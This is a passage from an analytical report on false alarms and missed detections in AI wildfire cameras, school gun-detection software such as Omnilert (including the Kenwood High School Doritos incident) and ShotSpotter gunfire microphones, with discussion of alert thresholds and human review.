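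The two arrangements put the burden of false alerts on different people. CAL FIRE's own staff see every one of them, which costs the agency time, but they also know about the other calls coming in and can send a crew at once. A Pano AI customer is spared most of the false alerts. Unless the company shares its records, though, the customer doesn't see which alerts the analysts dismissed and can't find out whether any of them were fires. (Schools that buy gun detection with vendor review have the same problem.)

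Some customers also check alerts themselves. In June 2024 a Pano AI camera detected smoke in Mason County, Washington, and the state's Department of Natural Resources confirmed that it wasn't from a residential burn before alerting local responders. By contrast, a system in Orange County, California, uses infrared sensors to look for heat and alerts firefighters without any human check. The Mountain Journal's *AI and fire fighting* (2025), an overview by an Australian firefighter, found nothing published on how effective the system has been.

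### Fog, dust and sunsets

The usual false triggers are fog, clouds, cloud shadows, tractor dust, insects near the lens and smoky truck exhaust. Pano AI's analysts have also had to screen out industrial smoke and geyser plumes. When the Australian Capital Territory first installed its system, the software flagged sunrise and sunset every day, according to the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Canberra's bushfire safety enhanced by emerging technology*.

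Waiting for another image removes many false alarms, because dust settles and cloud shadows move on, but it adds some delay. EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness*, a report by an electricity research institute on a 2021 pilot of Pano AI's system, calculates the shortest possible detection time. The cameras turned once a minute, and detection needed at least three turns: one with no smoke, a second that showed smoke, and a third on which an analyst could confirm it. Confirmation therefore came at least two minutes after the last clear view.

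The other remedy is to retrain the software on the reviewers' answers. The Express Tribune reported that Suzann Leininger, a CAL FIRE intelligence specialist, watches recorded video of what the software identified as fire and tells it whether it was right. Hundreds of specialists across the state do the same. Neal Driscoll, who directs ALERTCalifornia, told the Los Angeles Times for *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023) that the software improves each time an official confirms a fire. The Canberra service also credits its staff's answers with reducing false sightings, though it gives no numbers.

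Reviewers' answers teach the software much more about false alarms than about misses. Reviewers label only what the software flagged, so a faint plume it missed is added to the training data only if someone goes back to the video after an emergency call. Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training data as correct labels. A "no" can mean either that there is no smoke or that the smoke is not an emergency, as with a planned burn. If a reviewer answers "no" to a planned burn, the software may learn to ignore smoke that looks just like a wildfire's. Separate answers for "not smoke" and "smoke, but no emergency" would avoid this.

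### Fires found before anyone called

CAL FIRE says that the cameras detected more than half of the 3,600 fires before a 911 call. It gives no period for the count, which appears on a page covering achievements from 2019 to 2026. Jacobs, in *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection*, attributes about 3,600 incidents to a single 12-month span. *Wildfire Management*, Howard's (2025) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the software detected over 1,200 confirmed fires in 2023. If all 3,600 fell in one year, the system now finds about three times as many fires as it did in 2023. If 3,600 is the total since the system started, it has found fewer than 900 a year since 2023.

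The share of fires found before a call seems to have risen from 40% in the first months of use, starting in July 2023. For comparison, Pano AI says it detected 725 fires in the United States in 2025. A meteorologist at Arizona's largest utility told Pineda and Peterson that Pano AI's alerts come on average about 45 minutes before the first 911 call.

None of these figures includes the fires that the cameras missed, so none is a detection rate. CAL FIRE has most of what it needs to count the missed fires. Staff could take each fire that the public reported first, find the cameras that faced it, and replay the recordings to see when smoke became visible, whether the software flagged it and whether a reviewer dismissed it. This would still miss fires that nobody reported, but those are few and mostly small. The published counts also omit false alerts, so readers can't tell from them how long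 dispatchers took to review alerts in order to find the 3,600 fires.

The counts also don't measure how many fires would have been serious without the cameras. A detection two minutes before a 911 call counts the same as one two hours before. Brent Pascua, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, says that crews have sometimes put out fires that nobody ever called in. Some of those would have grown overnight, and others would have gone out by themselves. Driscoll estimates that the Trotter Fire of 2023, which crews contained at 52 acres, might have reached nearly 4,000 without the cameras. He may be right, but he founded the program, and his estimate can't be tested.

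A better test would use CAL FIRE's own target of keeping 95% of fires to 10 acres or less. The agency could compare the share of fires that stayed that small before and after the software arrived, in similar weather. It could also compare the six trial units with the other units, which got the software some weeks later, although part of one summer is a short period for a comparison.

### What outside evaluations have found

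Washington State reported "zero missed incidents" within its Pano AI cameras' coverage in 2024, along with a notable drop in false positives. The claim comes from *Smart Smoke Signals*, the state's entry for an award, which gives neither the number of fires nor the method of counting. If a fire behind a ridge is outside coverage because no camera could see it, the figure excludes a major cause of misses. The number of fires also matters, because with no misses in 30 fires, for instance, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%.

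The EPRI pilot, which included two camera stations for a utility in Oregon and 13 for one in California, produced better figures. With the final version of the software, Pano AI's system detected 60% of test fires within 4 minutes of visible smoke and 85% within 10 minutes. After human screening, customers received more than 50 wildfire alerts, over 90% of them accurate. EPRI also reports that the false positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October, and credits improvements in the software. It doesn't say what these are percentages of, and part of the drop may be seasonal, because dust, haze and light differ between July and October. The plan was also to count missed real wildfires, but the report gives no figure.

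The utility Xcel Energy has 126 cameras in Colorado. Howard cites a lightning fire in the state in June 2024 that a utility's cameras found early enough for crews to hold it to 3 acres, but one success is weak evidence of how often the cameras succeed.

The most promising trial is in Australia. Forest Fire Management Victoria's *Testing AI's potential for early bushfire detection* describes cameras mounted on fire lookouts, in a state where trained observers staff 64 lookouts. The observers' sightings don't depend on the software, so the trial could use them to measure misses and delay directly, at least during the hours when they are on duty. The agency's October 2024 description gives no results. The figures published elsewhere in Australia are again counts of detections. The Premier of South Australia (2026) reported 50 fires detected in the 2024–25 season and 25 in the season before,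 with a human analyst reviewing each alert.

A second benefit of keeping the observers is that they can report fires the cameras miss. The forestry agencies in Victoria and New South Wales say the cameras will complement their observers. In Canberra, by contrast, a tower operator said that staff had to be in the towers on days of high fire danger "as recently as last year", but that the cameras now give the first notice. This spares staff long and sometimes dangerous shifts, but it also removes the observers who would have noticed the cameras' failures on the days when those failures could do the most harm.

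In the GAO's testimony to Congress, Howard said that human verification reduces false alerts, but that cameras can miss fires behind natural barriers and that agencies may hesitate to adopt such tools without more evidence that they work. The GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes the effectiveness of detection technologies as "still being assessed". Neither document gives an error rate for cameras.

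A federal inspector general's audit of smoke sensors that sample the air, rather than cameras, suggests why independent checks are useful. According to Kurrant's *U.S. Federal Audit Finds AI Wildfire Sensors Failed to Reliably Detect Fires*, one partner in the program received 13 alerts in a year, and nine were false. Three of the four real alerts arrived after somebody had called 911, but a count of fires detected would have recorded all four as successes. In Tennessee, four sensors within a mile and a half of a brush fire all failed to detect it. These numbers are small and don't measure how well cameras work.

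### Faint smoke and fixed thresholds

Laboratory tests can count misses because every test image has a label. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two publicly available detectors on 4,306 labeled images. Each detector draws boxes around suspected fire or smoke and scores each box. In the simplest version of the test, an image raised an alert if its highest score reached the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. A software update may therefore change an agency's miss rate without the agency knowing, even if the threshold stays the same.

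Sandireddy's remedy is to set the threshold from examples. Take n images known to contain fire or smoke, none of them used in training, and sort their scores from lowest to highest. To miss no more than a share α of such images, set the threshold at the score in position k, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋,

that is, α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 images and a target of 5%, k is 50, so the threshold is the fiftieth-lowest score. If a new smoke image comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places among theirs, and the chance that it lands below the fiftieth is at most 5%.

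Sandireddy split the images in half at random 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. On average the method met its targets. When the threshold was set to miss 5% of positive images, 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images triggered false alerts, depending on the detector and the rule for combining boxes. Cutting misses to 1% raised the false alert rate to between 6.7% and 21.9%. Any of these rates would produce too many false alerts for a network that takes 7 million images a day. However, many of the harmless test images were chosen because they resemble fire or smoke, so ordinary hillsides should cause fewer errors.

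The detectors met the 5% target for missed images only when all positive images were counted together. They found more than 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of images with smoke alone, so they missed over 8% of those. This weakness matters because a distant wildfire usually shows smoke before flames. A buyer who asks only for an overall detection rate could get a detector that performs best once flames are visible.

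Some of the missed images scored zero because the detector drew no box on them. They included a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze. Lowering the threshold can't recover such images without flagging every image. Ignoring very small boxes to cut noise made results worse at the strictest target, because the hardest real cases were small and distant.

A camera takes repeated images of a plume, so a detector has more than one chance to find it. But successive images show the same plume through the same haze, so a detector that misses the first will often miss the next two. The chance of missing three in a row therefore lies somewhere between 8.2%, the miss rate for a single image, and about 1 in 1,800, the rate if each miss were independent. A test on single images can't show where in that range it falls.

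General-purpose AI models cannot yet replace trained detectors. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, gave six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 112 frames with smoke and 84 clear ones from fixed wildfire cameras. Without any examples to learn from, the models found 51% to 64% of the smoke frames. When each frame came with an earlier, smoke-free view from the same camera, they found 55% to 74%, but four of the six also flagged more clear frames as smoke.

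Part of that improvement may have come from the timestamps. Each picture showed the time, and the gap between the two pictures differed for smoke frames and clear frames. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 168 frames with equal gaps and the clock hidden. The earlier view still raised the share of smoke found by 6.3 percentage points, but the average of that share and the share of clear frames correctly left unflagged rose by only 2.4 points. These figures imply that the false positive rate rose by about 1.5 points. Relying on change alone can cause many false alarms. In the original test, a simple program that looks for differences between two frames found 92% of the smoke but also flagged 43% of the clear frames.

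### Fires beyond the cameras' view

Software can detect smoke only where a camera can see it. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (Puech, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance from each of 817 Californian ignitions in 2024 to the nearest of ALERTCalifornia's 699 camera sites.

| Assumed range of a camera | Share of 2024 ignitions within range |
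|---|---|
| 5 km | 18.5% |
| 10 km | 49.8% |
| 20 km | 83.5% |
| 32 km | 92.8% |
| 50 km | 100% |

These figures are upper limits, because the calculation ignores hills and weather and assumes the cameras find every fire within range. The network's advertised daytime range of 60 miles (97 km) would cover every ignition on the list, but a small plume is much harder to see at that distance than a ridge. The number of fires the cameras can see early depends on how far away a young plume is visible, and increasing that distance from 10 to 20 km brings another third of all ignitions within range. The study argues for drones and assumes they find any fire they fly close enough to, so it is better evidence about where the cameras are than about which technology to buy.

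### A lower threshold on dangerous days

A crew that drives out to a patch of fog is unavailable for a real fire for an hour or so. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms take up time and attention. A late response to a real fire can make no difference or can lead to the loss of a town, depending mostly on the weather, so a fixed threshold can't be right for both a damp morning and a hot, windy afternoon.

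The cost rule from the first section can be used to estimate how far the threshold should move between a quiet day and a dangerous one. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that on a quiet day the odds against smoke in a given image are 10,000 to 1, and a late start does 50 times as much harm as a wasted trip. A crew should go only if the evidence is at least 200 times as likely to come from a fire as from something harmless (10,000 ÷ 50). On a dangerous day, suppose fires are four times as common and a late start does five times as much harm. The odds are now 2,500 to 1 and the harm ratio is 250, so evidence only 10 times as likely to come from a fire is enough. The two changes multiply, so the evidence needed falls by a factor of 20.

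Victoria already adjusts its response to the fire danger. On high-danger days, firefighting aircraft take off as soon as local brigades get a call, without waiting for a crew to report from the ground, according to The Mountain Journal. The state accepts some wasted flights in return for reaching real fires sooner. A camera reviewer can make a similar adjustment. On a calm, humid night, waiting for one more two-minute sweep adds little risk and may show that the apparent smoke is mist. In a strong, dry wind, the reviewer should send someone and keep watching.

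The threshold should depend on location as well as weather. It can be higher in towns, where people usually report a fire within minutes, and should be lowest in remote areas at night.

Several things limit how far an agency should go in acting on weaker alerts on dangerous days. Wind raises dust, so more harmless scenes will look like smoke and the same score will be weaker evidence. Crews are also scarcer, so each wasted trip does more harm. In the most extreme winds, such as those that drove the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, early detection is less useful because the fire moves too fast for the first crews to stop. A miss therefore matters less, although an early alert could still help people evacuate.

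An agency also cannot assume that a threshold calibrated in ordinary weather will work on days of high fire danger. Sandireddy's guarantee holds only when new images resemble the calibration examples, so those days need their own examples. Under the formula above, a 5% miss target requires at least 19 examples and a 1% target at least 99, because with fewer the rule flags every image. A threshold based on only 19 images would still vary greatly depending on which images were chosen. California probably has enough recordings to calibrate a threshold for hot, windy days in general, but a small agency with a few cameras would have to borrow examples from elsewhere and check that they resemble its own hillsides.

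## Gun detection in schools

Several American companies sell software that looks for guns in the video from a school's existing security cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that one of them, Omnilert of Virginia, says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. A fire crew sent needlessly to a foggy hillside loses about an hour, but when software mistakes something in a student's hand for a gun, armed police may confront a child.

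### From camera frame to police call

Omnilert's software searches video frames for people and the objects around them. When an object resembles a firearm, the software estimates how likely it is to be one. If the estimate reaches the threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image. If they think it may show a gun, they send the school district an alert with an enlarged picture, a short video and the camera's location. The software looks only for visible guns, so it can't find a pistol hidden in a backpack.

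Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland bought the system in 2023 and had connected all its schools by the following spring. Staff in the district's Department of School Safety review each alert that Omnilert forwards. If they validate it, they call the county police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

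Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later examined two years of use and found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. The district still received thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police.

A lawsuit against the district describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some of them involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a toy gun is a false alarm if the hazard is a firearm, even though the software recognized the shape correctly. Some alerts may also have shown real guns that police officers were carrying lawfully. But someone who knows only that an alert has come in should still put the chance that it needs police below 1%.

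### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos, and the software flagged something in his hand as a possible firearm. According to the lawsuit, it put the probability at 90%. If forwarded alerts typically score that high, the scores are far too high to be real probabilities.

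Omnilert's staff thought the image looked like a gun and forwarded it. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told The Baltimore Banner that the mistake was due to the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it. He said most people would still think it looked like a gun. Allen, who saw the picture when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy.

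The district received the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of its safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police had reviewed and canceled it. Under the district's procedure, the matter should have ended there.

The principal, Kate Smith, had also received the alert by text message. She opened the linked video and paused it to enlarge the image. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The lawsuit alleges that she sent him a screenshot of the original footage. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

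*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the lawsuit's account, in which at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. According to the lawsuit, they ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The Baltimore Banner, describing body camera footage, reported that officers detained the whole group but searched only one student. The same article put the alert's cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The inspector general also found that the principal had reported an alert that reviewers had already canceled.

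The district's reviewers correctly determined within two minutes that there was no gun, but armed police still responded. This route to the police would also have been too slow if the gun had been real, because the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's findings. One police employee helped to cancel the alert, correctly, before the department sent anyone, but word of the cancellation didn't reach the officers who went to the school.

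The cancellation arrived as a text message. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could easily miss the message. Smith told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and learned from police that they had cleared the school grounds. If she did forward a screenshot, the resource officer was even less likely to learn of the cancellation, because a screenshot doesn't change when a reviewer cancels the alert. The patrol officers heard that there was a person with a weapon, although the image was doubtful.

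It isn't clear how well Smith knew the procedure. Investigators heard that principals and other administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but the district produced no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. The district's spokeswoman first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. Her correction suggests that she may have been unsure of the rule, and a principal responding to an alert could easily have been unsure too.

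The district's procedure for catching false alerts caught this one, but the district had no reliable way to make the other people who had received the alert act on the reviewers' decision. Both the superintendent's claim and the lawsuit's therefore go too far. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do" by sending an alert for people to verify (Government Technology, *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*). The lawsuit claims nearly the opposite, that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

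The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees the same format. The recommendations also called for school executives and county police to train on the procedure twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators in November 2025, with police taking part. It also said the findings affirmed its account of the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Omnilert* page lists a second false alarm in the county that November, at Parkville High School.

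Sending alerts to fewer people and showing them in one format would address the causes directly. Training is a weaker remedy because a principal would have to remember the rule months later, while looking at what looks like a picture of an armed student on her phone. None of these measures would reliably stop a mistaken report once it had reached the police. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general's investigators found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

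*Omnilert Litigation*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Responding officers would also know when a call had started with an AI alert, and nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

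The check by dispatchers looks the most useful, since it could catch a canceled alert no matter who passed it on. It would fail if the caller reported only a person with a gun and the dispatcher couldn't connect the call to an alert. The rule on overriding cancellations also needs an exception for new evidence. A principal who sees a gun through the window should call the police without asking anyone.

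### The finding of no bias

Allen and his three friends are Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of color. The office found no bias, reasoning that the software considers only the object, not the race or gender of the person holding it. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part.

The inspector general's reasoning is good evidence against deliberate targeting, but it doesn't show that the software makes errors equally often for everyone. Software that isn't given a person's race could still make more mistakes with, for instance, darker hands in evening light if its training images included few of them. The district could test this by comparing how often students of different races appear in false alerts, allowing for how often the cameras record each group.

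Davis also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so examining the software can't answer it.

### Who should see an alert

Baltimore County sends alerts to many people, so if the reviewers wrongly dismiss a real gun, someone else may notice. But anyone who receives an alert can also call the police, so a false alarm can lead to a police call if just one person believes it. Suppose each of 15 recipients would believe 2% of false alerts, the error rate of the good reviewer in the first section. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would believe a given false alert is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. They all see the same picture, so their judgments would not be independent, and the real figure would be between 2% and 26%.

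Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year but sends alerts about possible weapons only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," Jason Stoddard, the district's director of school safety and security, told the Banner. In most cases his team can send the principal a picture of the student, ask who it is, and call the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon.

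Stoddard said that his district had had no false positives. Presumably he meant none that led to a police response, since he also described alerts about toys, so his zero can't be compared with Baltimore County's 99%. Baltimore County also has many more students, which gives it more chances for a rare failure. Under the narrow design, if the security team is unavailable or wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody else will see it. Sending every alert to a second trained reviewer would reduce that risk without notifying every principal.

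Omnilert's monitoring staff also review flagged objects before the district sees them. They remove 96%, so the district has to check only one in 25. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year for the service, or about $5 per student. ZeroEyes, a competitor, also sells gun detection with review by its own staff.

However, vendor review didn't prevent the Kenwood false alarm. Omnilert's staff confirmed an image that the district's reviewers dismissed within two minutes. Vendors also have reason to forward doubtful cases, because dismissing a real gun would look far worse for them than forwarding a false alarm. Forwarding doubtful cases is sensible if the district reviews the alert again, but it makes the vendor's confirmation a poor basis for sending police.

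When Omnilert announced the Baltimore County sale, it described automated responses such as locking doors, notifying police and sending alerts. Locking doors automatically may be reasonable, as automatic warning signs are on motorways, provided people can still get out. Calling the police automatically would bypass the district's reviewers, the only people who judged the Kenwood image correctly before officers arrived.

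The best arrangement is probably for the vendor to screen alerts first and for a small security team alone to decide whether to call the police. The evidence for this is thin, though, and consists mainly of one well-documented failure in Baltimore County and one official's favorable account of Charles County.

### The gun the cameras did not flag at Antioch High School

Human review of alerts doesn't help when the software fails to raise one. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded another student, Antonyous Henin, before killing himself. The school's cameras were running Omnilert's software under a contract worth more than $1 million. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the system was operational but issued no alert before the gunfire began.

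*Un superviviente de un tiroteo escolar demanda a la empresa* (Luis A., 2026) reports that Sean Braisted, the school district's spokesman, said the attacker's position meant the camera's image wasn't close enough for an accurate reading. Omnilert has given the same explanation. But Safe Schools for Alex, a campaign by the father of a student killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, reports that Omnilert's chief executive has also said the gun was not visible from the camera's position and that the software had not failed to recognize a firearm. The campaign adds that the system did raise an alert soon afterwards, when armed officers ran into the building. The system was therefore working and could recognize a gun in at least some places and positions.

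The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is right, and the recorded video should show that. If the gun was in view but too far away, it would have appeared as only a few pixels. A sharper or closer camera might have caught it. A lower threshold might have too, but it would also have caused more false alarms like the one at Kenwood. If the gun was hidden from the camera, no threshold would have helped, and the school needed a camera somewhere else or another kind of detector.

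In both cases, the system missed a real hazard. Henin sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. He alleges that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on distance, lighting and camera placement, and that the installer may have positioned the cameras badly. No court has established these claims.

The technology has also found real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six. Like the counts of fires found by cameras, this count shows that detection sometimes works but not how often it fails.

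### Adjusting the sensitivity of walk-through scanners

Evolv sells entrance scanners that use sensors and software to look for weapons under clothing and in bags. They can find guns that a camera can't see, but only if the person carrying the gun goes through a scanner.

Blad (2026) reports in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that districts using the most popular detection systems get repeated false alarms from spiral notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their laptops above their heads as they pass so that staff can tell what set off the sensors. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, told Blad that schools can reduce false alarms by lowering the sensitivity, but then risk missing guns and knives. The sensitivity setting may therefore be the school's own choice.

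Adjusting a detector's sensitivity doesn't guarantee few missed weapons or few false alarms. The Policing Project's *The Risks of Public Safety AI* describes a school where an unnamed weapons detection system produced 250 false alarms for every verified hit and missed a hunting knife that a student later used in a stabbing. However, a false alarm at an entrance usually leads to a bag check, so a school can tolerate far more of them than it could if each one brought armed police.

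The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how effective some of its products for schools were. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to change its marketing. It offered 65 districts the chance to end their contracts early, and later reported that five had asked to. The other 60 may have been satisfied or had nothing to replace the scanners with.

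New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway and then removed them. *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Bag of Doritos for a Pistol*, an article on the gun-advocacy site AmmoLand, says the scanners detected no firearms. We can't tell from this how many guns they missed, because there may have been none to find. To measure misses, testers would have to carry known weapons through the scanners.

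### The cost of an armed response

Allen started therapy after the incident and now avoids the benches where he had been sitting. His grandmother, whose first child died of a shotgun wound, can't talk about what happened to Allen without crying. According to the lawsuit, police also handcuffed his three friends, although the software had flagged only the object in Allen's hand.

The outcome could have been much worse. According to the lawsuit, one officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". When armed police respond to a false alarm, a frightened teenager might make a sudden movement and an officer might shoot. The chance may be small each time, but a district that sent police to every forwarded alert would take that risk thousands of times, with at least 99 needless responses for each warranted one.

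Suppose 1% of forwarded alerts are real. By the cost rule in the first section, sending armed officers to every forwarded alert would then make sense only if a miss were more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Some people would accept that ratio for a gun in a school. But an alert that reviewers have canceled is much less likely to be real. If reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of real alerts and correctly cancel 98% of false ones, about 1 in 1,900 canceled alerts is real. Sending officers to canceled alerts would make sense only if a miss were more than 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm.

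Even someone who accepted that ratio should first compare the armed response with a phone call. The relevant harm from a miss is the additional harm that would result from calling the safety office first and, if necessary, sending police a minute later. At Kenwood, a call that got through would have revealed the cancellation. The principal did try to contact safety staff at some point that evening, so the district also needs to make sure that somebody answers.

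What officers hear on the way also affects how much harm a false alarm does. A report of a suspicious person with a weapon prepares them for an armed suspect, while a report that software has flagged an object gives them a reason to look before they draw. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or a search. However, officers who have learned to expect a harmless object may approach an armed person too casually. Sending them the picture and the reviewers' current decision would help them judge the evidence for themselves.

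## Microphones that detect gunfire in cities

Microphones can detect a gun only when someone fires it, whereas cameras in schools may flag it beforehand. SoundThinking, a California company, sells ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that more than 170 municipalities have used to send police to gunfire. Officers who answer its alerts usually find no proof that anyone fired a gun. The company and its critics disagree about how many of those alerts are false.

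### From a bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter fixes microphones to light poles and similar structures, usually 15 to 20 per square mile. Software works out where a sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, it started about 170 meters closer to the first. The places that fit this difference in distance form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the source lies where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle of the arriving sound, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

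The software then classifies the sound. Max (2023) points out in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* that gunfire starts loudly and fades fast, but so do the sounds of firecrackers, backfiring cars and nail guns. Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. A company reviewer listens to the recording and confirms or dismisses the detection, aiming to alert police within 60 seconds of the shot. In New York, alerts took an average of 43 seconds in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024.

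The alert gives the location, the number of shots and whether there seems to be more than one shooter. New York police send officers to every alert, so the company's reviewer in effect decides whether they go.

### What reviewers hear and see

Local dispatchers and police reviewed possible gunshots until 2011, when ShotSpotter began using its own staff. In January 2023 the Associated Press described a confidential 19-page manual for these reviewers. They listen for the rhythm of gunfire and check whether the sound's waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". They can also see how many microphones picked up the sound and from which direction. Their training includes hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visits to rifle ranges.

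Reviewers may overrule the software in either direction. One factor in the manual is whether the reviewer is 100% certain of gunfire, which suggests a very strict threshold, but compelling audio can outweigh every other factor. In one Chicago murder case, the software labeled a sound a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence, though the reviewer may have been right about the sound. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether the software and a reviewer together would do better than the software alone, and that the company should test this.

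It is also unclear how often reviewers overrule the software. The company said in 2021 that reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. Max cites very different figures from a letter to a Chicago council committee. By his reading, over eleven months of 2021 reviewers rejected 648,332 sounds that the software had classified as gunfire, or 94%, and confirmed 43,060. For both figures to hold, reviewers would have had to judge at least 6.5 million sounds that year. Perhaps the Chicago count includes sounds that the software had already labeled as something else.

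Reviewers may have missed gunfire among the sounds they dismissed, whatever the software had called them. If 1% of the 648,332 dismissed sounds were gunfire, reviewers dismissed about 6,500 real incidents, or about one for every seven alerts they sent. Police never hear about these sounds unless somebody calls 911.

### Accuracy based on complaints

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It commissioned the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check these claims. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy in 2022 at 97.63% and the false positive rate at 0.36%. The 0.36% figure appears to be a false discovery rate, since it is a share of alerts.

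Both figures depend on complaints. When a police department reports a possible error, the company investigates and decides whether it sent a false alarm, missed a shooting or located it more than 25 meters from where it happened. If nobody complains, the alert counts as correct. An officer who finds an empty street can't prove that nobody fired a gun, and has little reason to file a report.

Edgeworth Analytics considered whether some departments complained too rarely. In the earlier edition of its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), excluding the tenth of clients that complained least lowered the 2021 accuracy rate only from 97.8% to 97.3%. But this test compares clients only with one another. If every department reported only one in twenty of its false alarms, excluding those that complained least would barely change the accuracy rate, although the true false discovery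 rate would be about 7% instead of 0.36%.

New York's records suggest that many false alarms go unreported. In June 2023 the police classified 5% of alerts as unfounded, meaning officers attributed the sound to something like firecrackers. That is 14 times the rate in Edgeworth's audit, a very large gap even though one month in one city may be unusual.

### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Dispatch records gave an outcome for 41,830 of them, and in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome, it was a crime likely to involve a gun. These crimes include illegal gun possession, so some of the cases may not have involved a shot. The review covered only alerts, so it couldn't count gunfire that the microphones missed.

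Frequent alerts, even if most are false, can also make officers more suspicious of people nearby and give them a reason to search residents. The inspector general read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert by number. In ten, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop or search someone. One man had sworn at passing officers, who noticed something heavy in his pocket and searched him partly because of "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby. They found no weapon.

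The New York City Comptroller sampled eight months of gunfire alerts between July 2022 and June 2023. An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if police found a gun, casings, a victim, video or a witness, made an arrest at the scene, or received a 911 call reporting a shooting. Between 8% and 20% of alerts met this standard, depending on the month. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122, judged 47 unfounded and left 771 unconfirmed. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert, although the police said the recorded closing time isn't always when officers leave.

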